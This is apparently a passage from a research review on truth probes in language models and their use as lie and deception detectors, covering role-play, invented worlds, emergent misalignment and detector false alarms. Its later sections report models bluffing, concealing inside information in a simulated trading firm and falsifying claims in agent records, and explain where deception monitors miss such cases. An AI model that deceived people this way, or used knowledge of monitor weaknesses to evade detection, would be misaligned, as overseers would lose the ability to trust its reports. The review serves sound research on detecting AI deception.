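Ying and colleagues came closer to this test. They trained truth probes on one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logical claims, fiction and ethics) and applied them to another. Their fictional set had about 1,200 statements, half of them correct within their story. In one pair, Peter Pan can or cannot fly, and in another, Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers or Tony Stark. The researchers presented each statement as the model's reply to a request for a fact, then averaged the hidden states over the reply.

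In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among all five kinds, so a probe trained without any fiction could rank statements that are correct in a story above incorrect ones. These results are somewhat biased in favour of transfer, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type that worked best across the same five kinds.

AUROC measures only how the scores are ordered within the fictional set. If correct fictional statements scored 3 and incorrect ones 1, the AUROC would be perfect, but a two-way probe that splits at zero would label them all true. If they scored −1 and −3, the AUROC would still be perfect, but the probe would label them all false. A high transfer AUROC therefore doesn't show whether "Peter Pan can fly" scores like a real truth, like a falsehood or like neither.

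The result does count against the idea that probes detect only truth about the real world, since neither Peter Pan statement describes a real person. It fits both the recall account and a broader notion of correctness that covers stories as well as facts. The request for "a fact" may have led the model to process the statements relative to the story's world. Asking about the real world instead could test this.

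### Shared and separate truth directions

According to the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, hidden states contain some directions that separate true from false statements of every kind, some that do so for several kinds, and some that do so for only one. To look for these directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all kinds of statement together, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. Several successive probes stayed accurate on all the data, so there was more than one general direction.

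After removing these, the researchers found further directions shared by definitions, real-world facts and fiction. They removed these shared directions too, then trained probes on one kind of statement at a time. Most of the probes were accurate on their own kind but close to chance on the others. So part of the truth signal for fiction seems to be shared with ordinary facts, and part seems specific to fiction.

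Ordinary cosine similarity often misses this kind of overlap, because it gives equal weight to every dimension, including those in which the hidden states barely vary. Ying and colleagues instead used the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states on the test data. Suppose the first entry of the hidden states has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mainly on the first entry.

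The Mahalanobis cosine predicted how well a probe would transfer, explaining 98% of the variation in AUROC compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Part of that success is mathematical, because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If a probe trained on fiction classifies fiction nearly perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores should also do well.

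The results were less clear when Ying and colleagues tried steering Llama 3.1 8B by adding truth directions to its hidden states. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured how far the log-probability of the right answer exceeded that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one dataset increased this gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, but they suggest that the model may make little use of a direction that works well for monitoring.

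### Moral judgements

Ying and colleagues tested ethical statements by giving models short descriptions of actions, each followed by the verdict "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The actions were ones that people generally agree about, such as giving a jury correct information. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth usually scored the accepted verdict higher. Models may therefore represent accepted moral verdicts partly as they represent true statements, but a probe that detected the expected reply would also succeed. The study didn't test actions that people disagree about.

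Two other studies examined moral judgements without using a truth probe. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga (2026) looked for the attention heads that influence whether a model continues a moral prompt with a word such as "justified" or "wrong". In all 14 models, these heads belonged to a circuit that the models also used for the other kinds of evaluation in the study. The heads accounted for about the same share of the effect in moral judgements as in the others, with a ratio of 1.00 in one version of the test and 0.90 in another. Hidden states also encoded which kind of standard applied, but removing the direction for that category weakened moral verdicts by only a few per cent. Models therefore seem to process a moral verdict much like any other evaluation, but the experiment didn't compare evaluations with statements of fact.

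Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes for six moral themes, including care, fairness and loyalty. The average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the themes overlap but remain distinct. For dilemmas in which two themes conflict, the direction was partly a combination of the two themes' directions, but most of its variance was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that the model represents the tension and has not settled on a verdict. Dilemmas would then be natural candidates for a "neither" label, but these probes detect what a moral question is about, and a model could represent a conflict in detail while still leaning strongly towards one side.

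### Contested political claims

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) provide the most direct evidence on disputed claims. They held out some of 9,192 uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia articles for testing and trained truth probes on the rest. They applied the probes to 360 claims about 12 political topics, including climate change and election integrity. The claims came in opposing pairs, one they expected American liberals to endorse and one they expected conservatives to endorse. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model replied.

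For claims expected to appeal to liberals, the median score in Llama 3.1 8B was 86% "true" with logistic regression on the full hidden state and 68% with a probe limited to eight sparse autoencoder latents. If disputed claims lay midway between true and false, their scores should have clustered near 50%. Both medians are higher, especially the first, although these scores are not calibrated probabilities.

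The same probes also gave different scores depending on the viewpoint the model was asked to adopt. The first median rose to 98% when the model was told to respond as a liberal Democrat, and both medians fell well below 50% when it was told to respond as a conservative Republican. Accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high in both conditions, though the latent-based probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative instruction.

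The effect was even clearer in separate probes for moral acceptability, which Kozlowski and colleagues trained on uncontroversial examples. For contested actions that they expected conservatives to endorse, the three types of probe gave median acceptability scores of 3% to 21% under the liberal instruction and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

There are two reasons to doubt that these results show how models represent undecided questions. First, a claim can be politically disputed without being undecided. One example, that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 US election, is false. The researchers used a language model to predict which side would endorse each claim and did not separate claims that evidence can settle from those that depend on values. Second, the probes may have detected the answer the model was about to give. Without any instruction about viewpoint, Llama tended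 to endorse the liberal claims and challenge the conservative ones, which broadly matches the probe scores.

The researchers repeated the test on seven more models from four families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In one unexpected result, the logistic regression probe for Gemma 3 4B gave conservative claims higher truth scores under the liberal instruction than under the conservative one.

### Whose opinion is it?

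Models also carry information about the political viewpoint a text expresses, which is different from whether its claims are true. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three models with about 7 billion parameters to write statements from the perspective of 552 US politicians. They trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to predict each politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale based on voting records. For politicians absent from the training data, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the positions based on voting records.

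Because the prompts named the politicians, a probe could have detected a stored fact about each person's party rather than the viewpoint of the text. But the same probes also worked for news outlets. In Llama 2 7B, the combined predictions of the 32 best heads had a correlation of 0.80 with an independent rating of the outlets' slant. Probes on individual heads also marked liberal and conservative passages in essays that named no speaker. Changing the heads' outputs along the probes' directions made the model's writing more liberal or more conservative.

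Such a signal could help identify opinions because it reflects whose view a sentence represents. Kim and colleagues did not compare theirs with a truth direction, and it covers only one political scale in one country. It also doesn't distinguish an opinion from a factual claim that one party makes more often.

### Tastes, missing details and the future

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that a two-way probe forces claims, including contested and underspecified ones, into "true" or "false", but their own "neither" statements all used invented names. No one seems to have published a test of a truth probe on statements of taste, such as "Lisbon is prettier than Porto", or on claims with a missing detail, such as a drug dose for a dog of unstated weight. There also seems to be no published test of whether a direction that separates subjective from objective statements is distinct from the truth direction.

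The closest evidence on future events comes from models' output. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used 29 phrases that referred to events from 2010 to 2028 without giving the year. Each phrase stopped just before a verb, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". A model that recalled each event's date should have shifted from "was" and "were" towards "is" and "will" for events near or after the end of its training data. All four models still favoured the past tense, even for events that had not happened when their training data ended. When the prompts named a year, the models shifted towards the present and future.

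The models therefore respond to an explicit date but don't reliably mark named future events as future. Familiar phrasing may explain part of this, since sentences that begin "During the Winter Olympics" usually describe something that has already happened. The test also only covers events that already have names, which rules out the distant future. A truth probe could be applied to claims that name no event, such as a claim about rain in Lisbon on 1 January 2040, but no published study seems to have tried one on claims about the future.

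## Does playing a role or adopting an invented world change what a truth probe reads?

A model playing Charles Darwin will state, falsely but in character, that light travels through the aether, a substance nineteenth-century physicists believed filled space. Assigning a role in the prompt shifts truth-probe scores, but the character's false beliefs do not score like true statements. Further training can shift the scores more, as can a conversation in which the model has already committed to a claim. It is still unclear whether these shifts reflect what the model treats as true or only how well a statement fits the surrounding text.

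### Beliefs a historical figure would have held

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested 15 roles: ten historical figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each role, another model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Both sets are false today, so if a probe tracked only present-day truth, playing the role should affect its readings on both sets in the same way.

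They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B these roles in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 first-person questions and answers about the character's life, without a name
- persona fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, which trains the model towards a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then on self-descriptions it generates in the role

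The comparison models had emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, had made them give some harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.

Llama mostly adopted the roles. It answered questions about its identity in character every time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning, but only half the time with 32 questions and answers.

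To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores of a linear truth probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements:

calibrated score = (s − m₀)/(m₁ − m₀)

Here s is the statement's raw score, m₀ is the average for ordinary false statements and m₁ is the average for ordinary true ones. If those averages are −3 and 5, a raw score of −1 becomes (−1 + 3)/8, or 0.25. An ordinary falsehood therefore scores about 0 and an ordinary truth about 1. The main results for Llama were:

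| Training | What was measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | The character's false beliefs | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | False beliefs, minus the change for rejected falsehoods | +0.124 |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | Historical-evil falsehoods | +0.28 |

Historical-evil falsehoods deny documented atrocities or praise the people responsible.

The three rows measure different things. The middle figure is a difference between two sets of statements at layer 30. At layer 56, which supplied the 0.28, the same difference was 0.201 after Open Character Training and −0.029 after persona fine-tuning. The last row uses different statements, and some of them, such as the claim that Hitler was a visionary leader, are value judgements as much as factual claims. In a separate comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues matched the amount of training at 7,049 examples.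 Training Llama to play Ada Lovelace raised scores for her false beliefs by 0.17, while misalignment training raised scores for historical-evil falsehoods by 0.44.

After persona fine-tuning, the truth probe's average score was 0.43 for the characters' false beliefs and 0.86 for truths the characters would have accepted. Fine-tuning had raised the score for false beliefs by only 0.05, from about 0.38, so most of it was not due to the role.

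The models' behaviour only partly matched these scores. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, Llama defended the character's false belief 14% of the time after persona fine-tuning and 62% after Open Character Training. The misaligned model defended its falsehoods 56% of the time, even though its probe scores had moved further. Misaligned models also tended to defend ordinary factual errors, whose probe scores had barely changed. The persona fine-tuned models, however, defended statements with higher probe scores more often, from about 7% of the time for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it.

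### A smaller fall, not a rise

All four methods produced a gap between the falsehoods a character would have believed and those it would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues computed it from raw scores as

gap = (change for believed falsehoods) − (change for rejected falsehoods)

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.93 after persona fine-tuning, 0.46 with 32 questions and answers, and 0.56 after Open Character Training. These figures are not on the 0-to-1 scale, so they don't contradict the small changes in the table.

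A positive gap also doesn't mean that the believed falsehoods rose. With a system prompt, the average changes at layer 30 were:

| Statements | Change in raw score |
|---|---|
| Falsehoods the character believed | −0.91 |
| Falsehoods the character rejected | −1.88 |
| Truths accepted in the character's time | −1.61 |
| Truths about the modern world | −1.73 |

The role prompt lowered the probe's scores for every group of statements, and lowered them least for the character's false beliefs. If the probe measured agreement with the character, scores should also have fallen further for truths the character would have denied (such as germ theory, for someone who lived before the 1850s) than for truths the character accepted. Prompts, questions and answers, and persona fine-tuning produced no significant difference of this kind, although the two sets of truths were not matched by topic.

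Part of the gap also appeared without facts about the right character. In Llama's layer 30, the gap was 0.88 with 32 questions and answers about the character, 0.67 with 32 about the lives of the other 14 characters, and about 0.35 with encyclopedia facts. Text about lives in the past may therefore favour old beliefs in general. In Qwen3-8B, however, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

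A separate probe could tell believed from rejected falsehoods with 95% accuracy, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. A cosine near zero doesn't prove that two signals are unrelated, as the earlier comparison of confidence and accuracy showed, but the truth probe's scores also indicate that it isn't simply detecting what the character would endorse. Believed falsehoods averaged −1.10, rejected ones −0.97, and truths from the period +0.41. The model evidently encodes which falsehoods belong to a past worldview without placing them closer to true statements.

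### Fictional roles

Sturgeon and colleagues also created ten fictional roles, including HAL 9000, Gandalf and C-3PO. For these roles, they counted a statement as "believed" if it was true in the character's universe, such as "The Force binds the galaxy together" for C-3PO. They published no separate probe scores for these roles.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested other fictional roles in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They placed a true answer and a role's false answer after the same role prompt and tested whether a probe ranked the true one higher. They had trained the probe on plain facts and on questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. Across 15 roles in Llama 3.3 70B, its average AUROC was 0.976, so the hidden states still separated true answers from the role's false ones.

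The wizard from the Harry Potter books had the lowest score, 0.892, followed by the citizen of Star Trek's Federation, at 0.894. In Gemma 3 27B, the wizard's score fell to 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models entangle facts about these fictional worlds with facts about the real one because training texts describe them in such detail. Ambiguous questions may also lower the scores. For example, "Is a winged horse a living animal?" could be about zoology or about a myth.

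### A world learned from documents

A model can also learn an invented world from training documents, without being asked to play a role. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote four versions of the same news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents. The versions differed only in the main reason they gave for people's use of AI assistants: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or finishing a task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B separately on about 12,000 documents from each version, with three training runs per version.

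They computed a truth direction in the original model from statements about cities and Spanish translations, including negated statements, and kept it fixed. They then used it to score claims from all four worlds, without a conversation or role prompt. In each model, claims from its own world scored as more true than claims from the other three.

Three checks make this result more convincing:

- Negation should lower the score of a claim the model accepts and raise the score of one it rejects. In all 12 trained models, negating the claims lowered the scores for the model's own world relative to those for the other three.
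- The main test used one claim per world in five wordings. A second test used nine distinct claims per world, so the result doesn't rest on a single sentence.
- The fixed direction still separated true from false statements that had not been used to find it. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 in every model, with a median of 0.96.

The negation check is evidence that the probe isn't merely detecting familiar topics, since a negated claim has nearly the same words as the original. But the probe could still be detecting how probable a sentence is, because a model trained on one world should also assign lower probability to sentences that deny that world.

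The other two checks also have limits. The nine claims came from the descriptions Kumar and colleagues used to build each world, so they don't test whether a model draws new conclusions from what it has learned. The held-out statements covered the same kinds of fact as the statements used to find the direction, so they show that the probe still worked after fine-tuning, but not that it works equally well on claims about people's motives.

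These worlds are also easier to adopt than a flat Earth. The original model had not learned a settled answer about users' main motive, so training may have filled a gap, whereas a role requires the model to contradict something it has already learned. The own-world advantage only compares worlds, so a model's own world could score higher than the others but still lower than an ordinary truth.

### How earlier text moves the score

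A statement's score can change with the sentences before it, even without any training or role. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models school science questions, each with relevant premises and a proposed answer. One question was whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. Its premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls during winter there, and each premise was marked "correct" or "incorrect".

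These are average probabilities from a mean-difference probe on Llama 2 7B, which had learned from examples without premises:

| Proposed answer | Premises in the text | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Marked correct | 0.71 |
| Right | Marked incorrect | 0.54 |
| Wrong | Marked incorrect | 0.46 |
| Wrong | Marked correct | 0.31 |

Relevant premises moved the scores in the right direction. The labels also affected the scores, although a model relying on its own knowledge of New York should have ignored a label that called a true premise incorrect. In the later layers of another model, OLMo 7B, the version trained to follow instructions gave more weight to these labels than the base version.

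Irrelevant text also moved the scores. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters, the average shift was 0.68 times as large as the shift from genuine premises. With unrelated sentences, it was 0.79 times as large. Training the probe on examples that included premises reduced these ratios only to 0.51 and 0.61.

The scores of earlier statements also seem to affect those of later ones. In Llama 2 13B, Schouten and colleagues moved the hidden states of the premises backwards along the truth direction. This lowered the probabilities of answers that followed from the premises, by at most about ten percentage points, and raised those of answers that contradicted them. The model therefore uses something along this direction when it relates one statement to another.

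Conversations can have a larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions at different points in prewritten conversations. They supplied both answers in turn and read the hidden state at the "Yes" or "No". Their measure was

margin = Σ (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

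A negative margin means the probe favours the wrong answers overall. The researchers first found a direction whose readings flipped after a user announced "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers. To avoid measuring only obedience to the user, they trained a second probe on data that included opposite-day examples, where it still had to identify the true answers.

The second probe's margin stayed positive throughout the conversations for ordinary science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's subject. This happened when the model in the script claimed to be conscious, and when it described the spiritual power of chakras and called itself a god. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side the model was taking.

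Openly fictional stories had much less effect. After the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the Sun at a user's request, its scores on related questions barely changed. A story's writer doesn't assert the false claims in it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think it more likely that the model takes on a role in the conversation than that its knowledge changes.

### Belief or coherence?

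If a truth probe tracks what a model treats as true, its scores should change only when the model receives evidence or learns something new. A change of setting should be enough to change the scores if the probe tracks coherence with the text so far. The alternating argument fits coherence better, since the changes of speaker gave the model no new facts about itself. The effect of random characters fits neither account, because such text contains no evidence and nothing for a later statement to agree with.

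Results from the models trained on invented worlds rule out the simplest coherence account, in which a probe reads whether a statement fits the text before it. The probe scored those models on statements with no text before them. One could widen the account to include agreement with the training documents, but it would then be hard to distinguish from belief, because models learn nearly everything from documents.

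Von Klinski and colleagues tested two versions of the coherence account more directly. In one test, after 16 rounds of a game that rewarded wrong answers, the model gave the next wrong answer almost all of the probability and the right one about 1%. A probe trained on bare factual statements still ranked right answers above wrong ones in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, with AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.956, but reached only 0.592 in Gemma 4 31B. So in the first two models, the truth direction tracked more than how likely the next words were. But the prompt also stated the correct assessment of each question, so the right answer still agreed with part of the text.

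The other test gave the model a character with a private false belief. Nora, for example, thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt explained that her reply might or might not agree with that view. These are the AUROCs for ranking the true answer above Nora's:

| Format of the probe's training statements | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 0.621 | 0.906 | 0.001 |
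| Replies in a chat | 0.791 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The two probes were trained on the same facts, but in different formats and on hidden states from different tokens. These differences reversed the result in both Gemma models. A score near zero means that the probe nearly always ranked the character's false belief higher. The hidden states clearly distinguished the two answers, and the training format determined which one the probe classified as true. There may therefore be no general answer as to which of the two readings is right for truth probes.

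The results for historical roles count against a strong coherence account, because a role prompt alone did not make the character's falsehoods score like truths. They are weaker evidence about what the model treats as true when it speaks in character. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, and a model playing Darwin can stay in character while a user tells it something false. They report similar results when they moved the statements to the model's own turn, but the experimenters had written those statements, so the test doesn't cover falsehoods that the model itself chose to produce. Lampinen and colleagues found that replayed conversations and ones the model had helped to write changed its scores in much the same way, which makes this gap less worrying for prompts.

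The layer also matters. The probes for historical roles were trained on plain text but tested on statements in a chat format. In Llama, a probe trained this way separated true from false chat statements with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The layer-30 results, including the 0.124 for Open Character Training, are therefore less reliable than those from layer 56.

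Training can also rotate the truth direction itself. In Llama's layer 56, the directions before and after misalignment training had a cosine similarity of 0.58. For Open Character Training, the average similarity was 0.40. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model. A retrained probe measures where the character's beliefs lie relative to ordinary truths and falsehoods in the new model, while the original probe measures whether the hidden states have moved along the old direction.

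For emergent misalignment, both gave a clear increase. Denials of atrocities rose by 0.29 on the retrained probe and 0.48 on the original one. For Open Character Training, the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods depended heavily on the method:

| Direction | Source of the 0 and 1 points | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Trained model | 0.201 | 0.089 |
| Original | Original model | 0.04 | 0.05 |
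| Original | Trained model | 0.39 | 0.08 |

The last two rows use the same direction and differ only in the scale. Believed and rejected falsehoods had nearly equal scores before training, so Llama's jump from 0.04 to 0.39 implies that ordinary truths and falsehoods ended up only about a tenth as far apart along the old direction, which makes the same small movement look ten times as large. In every version, the character's false beliefs moved towards the truth relative to the falsehoods it would have rejected, but the measured movement ranges from slight to more than a third of the distance between falsehoods and truths.

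## What goes wrong when truth probes meet such statements in lie detection?

The simplest way to turn a truth probe into a lie detector is to flag every assertion that the probe scores as false. This can go wrong when models guess, make honest mistakes, write stories or give opinions, because a two-way probe scores those sentences too, and some of them set off false alarms. If lies are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. A filter that removes these alarms can also hide cases in which a model pretends to know something.

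### One rule, six kinds of assertion

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying, which is making a false statement while believing it to be false. A model's beliefs are hard to establish, so in practice von Klinski and colleagues substitute the answer that the ordinary assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The table applies the rule to six kinds of assertion.

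| Assertion | Example | Is it a lie? | Likely score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "Riga is in Estonia", from a model that has learned otherwise | Yes | False | Correct flag |
| Honest mistake | "Obama was born in Chicago", from a model with that association | No | True, if the probe follows the model's associations | No flag, but the error gets through |
| Guess about an unknown name | "Staakess is probably in Marbate" | No | Either | False alarm if the score is "false" |
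| Bluff | "I know Staakess well, and it is in Marbate" | Only about the speaker's knowledge | Either | Miss if the score is "true" |
| Fiction | "The dragon landed on the bank", in a story the user requested | No | Uncertain | False alarm if the score is "false" |
| Opinion | "Lisbon is prettier than Porto" | No | Unknown | False alarm if the score is "false" |

A probe that tracked real-world truth instead of the model's associations would flag the model's honest mistakes. That would help a user who wants to check facts, but a lie detector using this probe would wrongly mark the model as lying.

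When a model bluffs, it makes a false claim about itself. Suppose it writes that it has checked the register and that Staakess has 4,000 residents. The model may have no evidence that the figure is wrong, but its claim to have checked is false. A probe that reads only the end of the sentence gives both claims a single score. Scoring the first claim separately might help, but training on statements about cities and translations doesn't prepare a probe for claims about the model itself. Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe's readings on such claims could reverse during a conversation.

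### Rare lies and frequent alarms

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 1,000 assertions: 900 truths it knows, 90 neither statements and 10 lies. The probe flags 2% of the truths, half of the neither statements and nine of the lies. A filter then removes 90% of the false alarms on neither statements and keeps all nine flagged lies.

| Assertions | Number | Flags | Average flags after the filter |
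|---|---|---|---|
| Known truths | 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Neither statements | 90 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Lies | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 72 | 31.5 |
| Share of flags that are lies | | 12.5% | 29% |

The probe catches 90% of the lies, but before filtering, only one in eight of its flags is correct. Neither statements make up 9% of the assertions but 62.5% of the flags. The filter more than doubles the share of correct flags, but even a perfect filter would raise it only to a third (9 of 27), because the known truths would still produce 18 false alarms.

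Now suppose that 20 of the 90 neither statements are bluffs, and that the probe and the filter treat them like the rest. The probe flags ten of them, and the filter removes nine of those flags. If bluffs count as deception, these are the results:

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 19 of 72 (26%) | 10 of 31.5 (32%) |
| Deceptions caught | 19 of 30 (63%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |

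With the filter, a larger share of the detector's flags are correct, but it catches only about half as many deceptions as before. The filter removes claims outside the model's knowledge, which include bluffs. Researchers who counted only lies would conclude that the filter had no drawback.

### False alarms in published tests

The assumed false-alarm rate of 2% on known truths may be too low. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, trained truth probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test used 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. The ranges below cover the three models.

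| Format | False answers flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 79% to 84% | 47% to 57% | 18% to 28% |
| Replies in a dialogue | 65% to 84% | 64% to 82% | 5% to 19% |

For two of the models, these probes classified only 61% to 73% of ordinary test statements correctly, so the models may not have known many of the facts.

Misleading answers are another problem for the rule. When asked what a hippopotamus eats, a model might reply that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. A perfect truth probe would not flag this sentence, because it is true. The bare-statement probes still flagged about half of the misleading answers. Their input didn't include the questions, so they could not detect that an answer was misleading. They must have classified true answers as false or responded to something else in the wording.

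Most other tests use deception probes, which learn from hidden states recorded while a model follows an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about truth probes. Levy (2024), in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, trained such a probe on Mistral-7B and tried it on ordinary requests:

- **Fiction:** The probe rated stories as much less honest than factual writing.
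- **Guesses:** It rated invented answers to questions such as what goes into a "Grinmoss Potion" as dishonest. The effect was smaller for questions that sounded less like fantasy, such as who wrote a nonexistent book.
- **Opinions:** It mostly stayed silent when the model gave an opinion, but it reacted when the model stated that it had no personal preferences.
- **Reasoning and code:** It reacted to correct answers. Changing "10 dollars" to "10 qubiots" in a subtraction problem was enough to affect its score.

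Levy suggests that the probe reacts whenever the model does something other than retrieve facts. This explanation resembles the recall account of truth probes. But the probe also tended to react to negative answers, which could explain its response to "I don't have personal preferences".

Deception probes can also flag a model for telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma 2 9B to act as a company spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. The model answered a damaging question truthfully, and a standard deception probe flagged the answer. On a set of similar scenarios, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained with more specific instructions did better. The best reached 0.697, but the researchers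 chose it after seeing the results.

Truth probes can also confuse following an instruction with telling the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the hidden states for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On questions of this kind, a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements had an AUROC of 0.07, so it nearly always rated the wrong answer as more truthful. Adding training examples in which the true answer broke an instruction fixed the problem, but only for the confusion the researchers had already identified.

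A test's design can hide such failures. Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on false answers from a model playing a role and true answers from the ordinary assistant. Most of the probes had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94, but the prompt alone revealed which answers were false. When both answers followed the same role prompt, one deception probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33.

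Results also depend on the threshold for flagging a reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, even though the probe judged each reply by its average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play replies, down from 96%.

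Even with the right threshold, reducing false alarms can mean missing many more lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified claims on records of AI agents at work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of the records with falsified claims when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. In the example with ten lies, the number caught would fall from about six to about two. Neutral turns are also an easy test, because they don't necessarily contain the guesses or fiction most likely to cause false alarms.

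### Disagreement without deceit

Researchers once took disagreement between a model's answer and a probe as a possible sign of lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small early models. They compared the models' own answers with those of linear probes on three sets of questions, and sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- **Confabulation:** The model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
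- **"Deception":** The model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- **Heterogeneity:** The model and the probe each do better on different questions.

They took the second label from earlier work and did not mean it to imply intent. Such cases were common only in CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims. GPT-J's own answers to those claims were right 50.4% of the time, about chance, so a poor prompt could explain much of the disagreement. Most of the other disagreements occurred when the model or the probe was unsure.

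The probes also had the advantage of having learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on such examples, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and by 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the third set. Larger models may behave differently, but a mismatch between a probe and a model's answer is still not enough to show intent to deceive.

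*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes four mistaken inferences about deception and tests them on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

The first mistake is to treat a model's later report as evidence of what it believed earlier. When a model is told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", it is in the same state in every run, so it has not yet made a choice particular to that run. The models' later answers were spread across the options, whereas they gave about 99.9% of the probability to a single option when the prompt had specified it as the choice.

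The second mistake is to assume that a model preferred the answer it gave. Models often choose words at random according to their probabilities, so a model can state a falsehood even when it assigns the truth a higher probability. Shkolnikov asked the models to count entries in an equipment log. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, even though the models usually preferred the true one.

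The third mistake is to assume that a model prefers a falsehood because it would mislead someone. In a simulated trading firm, the models preferred to conceal inside information more strongly when the manager did not already know about it, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. This is evidence that the preference depends on what the listener knows, but the effect nearly vanished in Qwen when the question was worded negatively.

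The fourth mistake is to attribute a deceptive strategy to the model when the strategy came from the prompt or training data. Telling the models how to conceal the information had much more effect than giving them a motive to conceal it.

For claims about hidden states, Shkolnikov cites an argument from Cooney and colleagues that testing lie detectors requires models that researchers can show to hold information contrary to what they say. The original argument is stricter, since the model must believe the opposite of its statement and know that it is lying in the context where it lies.

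Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe the claim, which would be an honest mistake. Or it may have learned a reflex, with no internal sign that the claim is false. If researchers label all three cases as lies, they penalise a detector for correctly not flagging the last two and reward it for wrongly flagging them.

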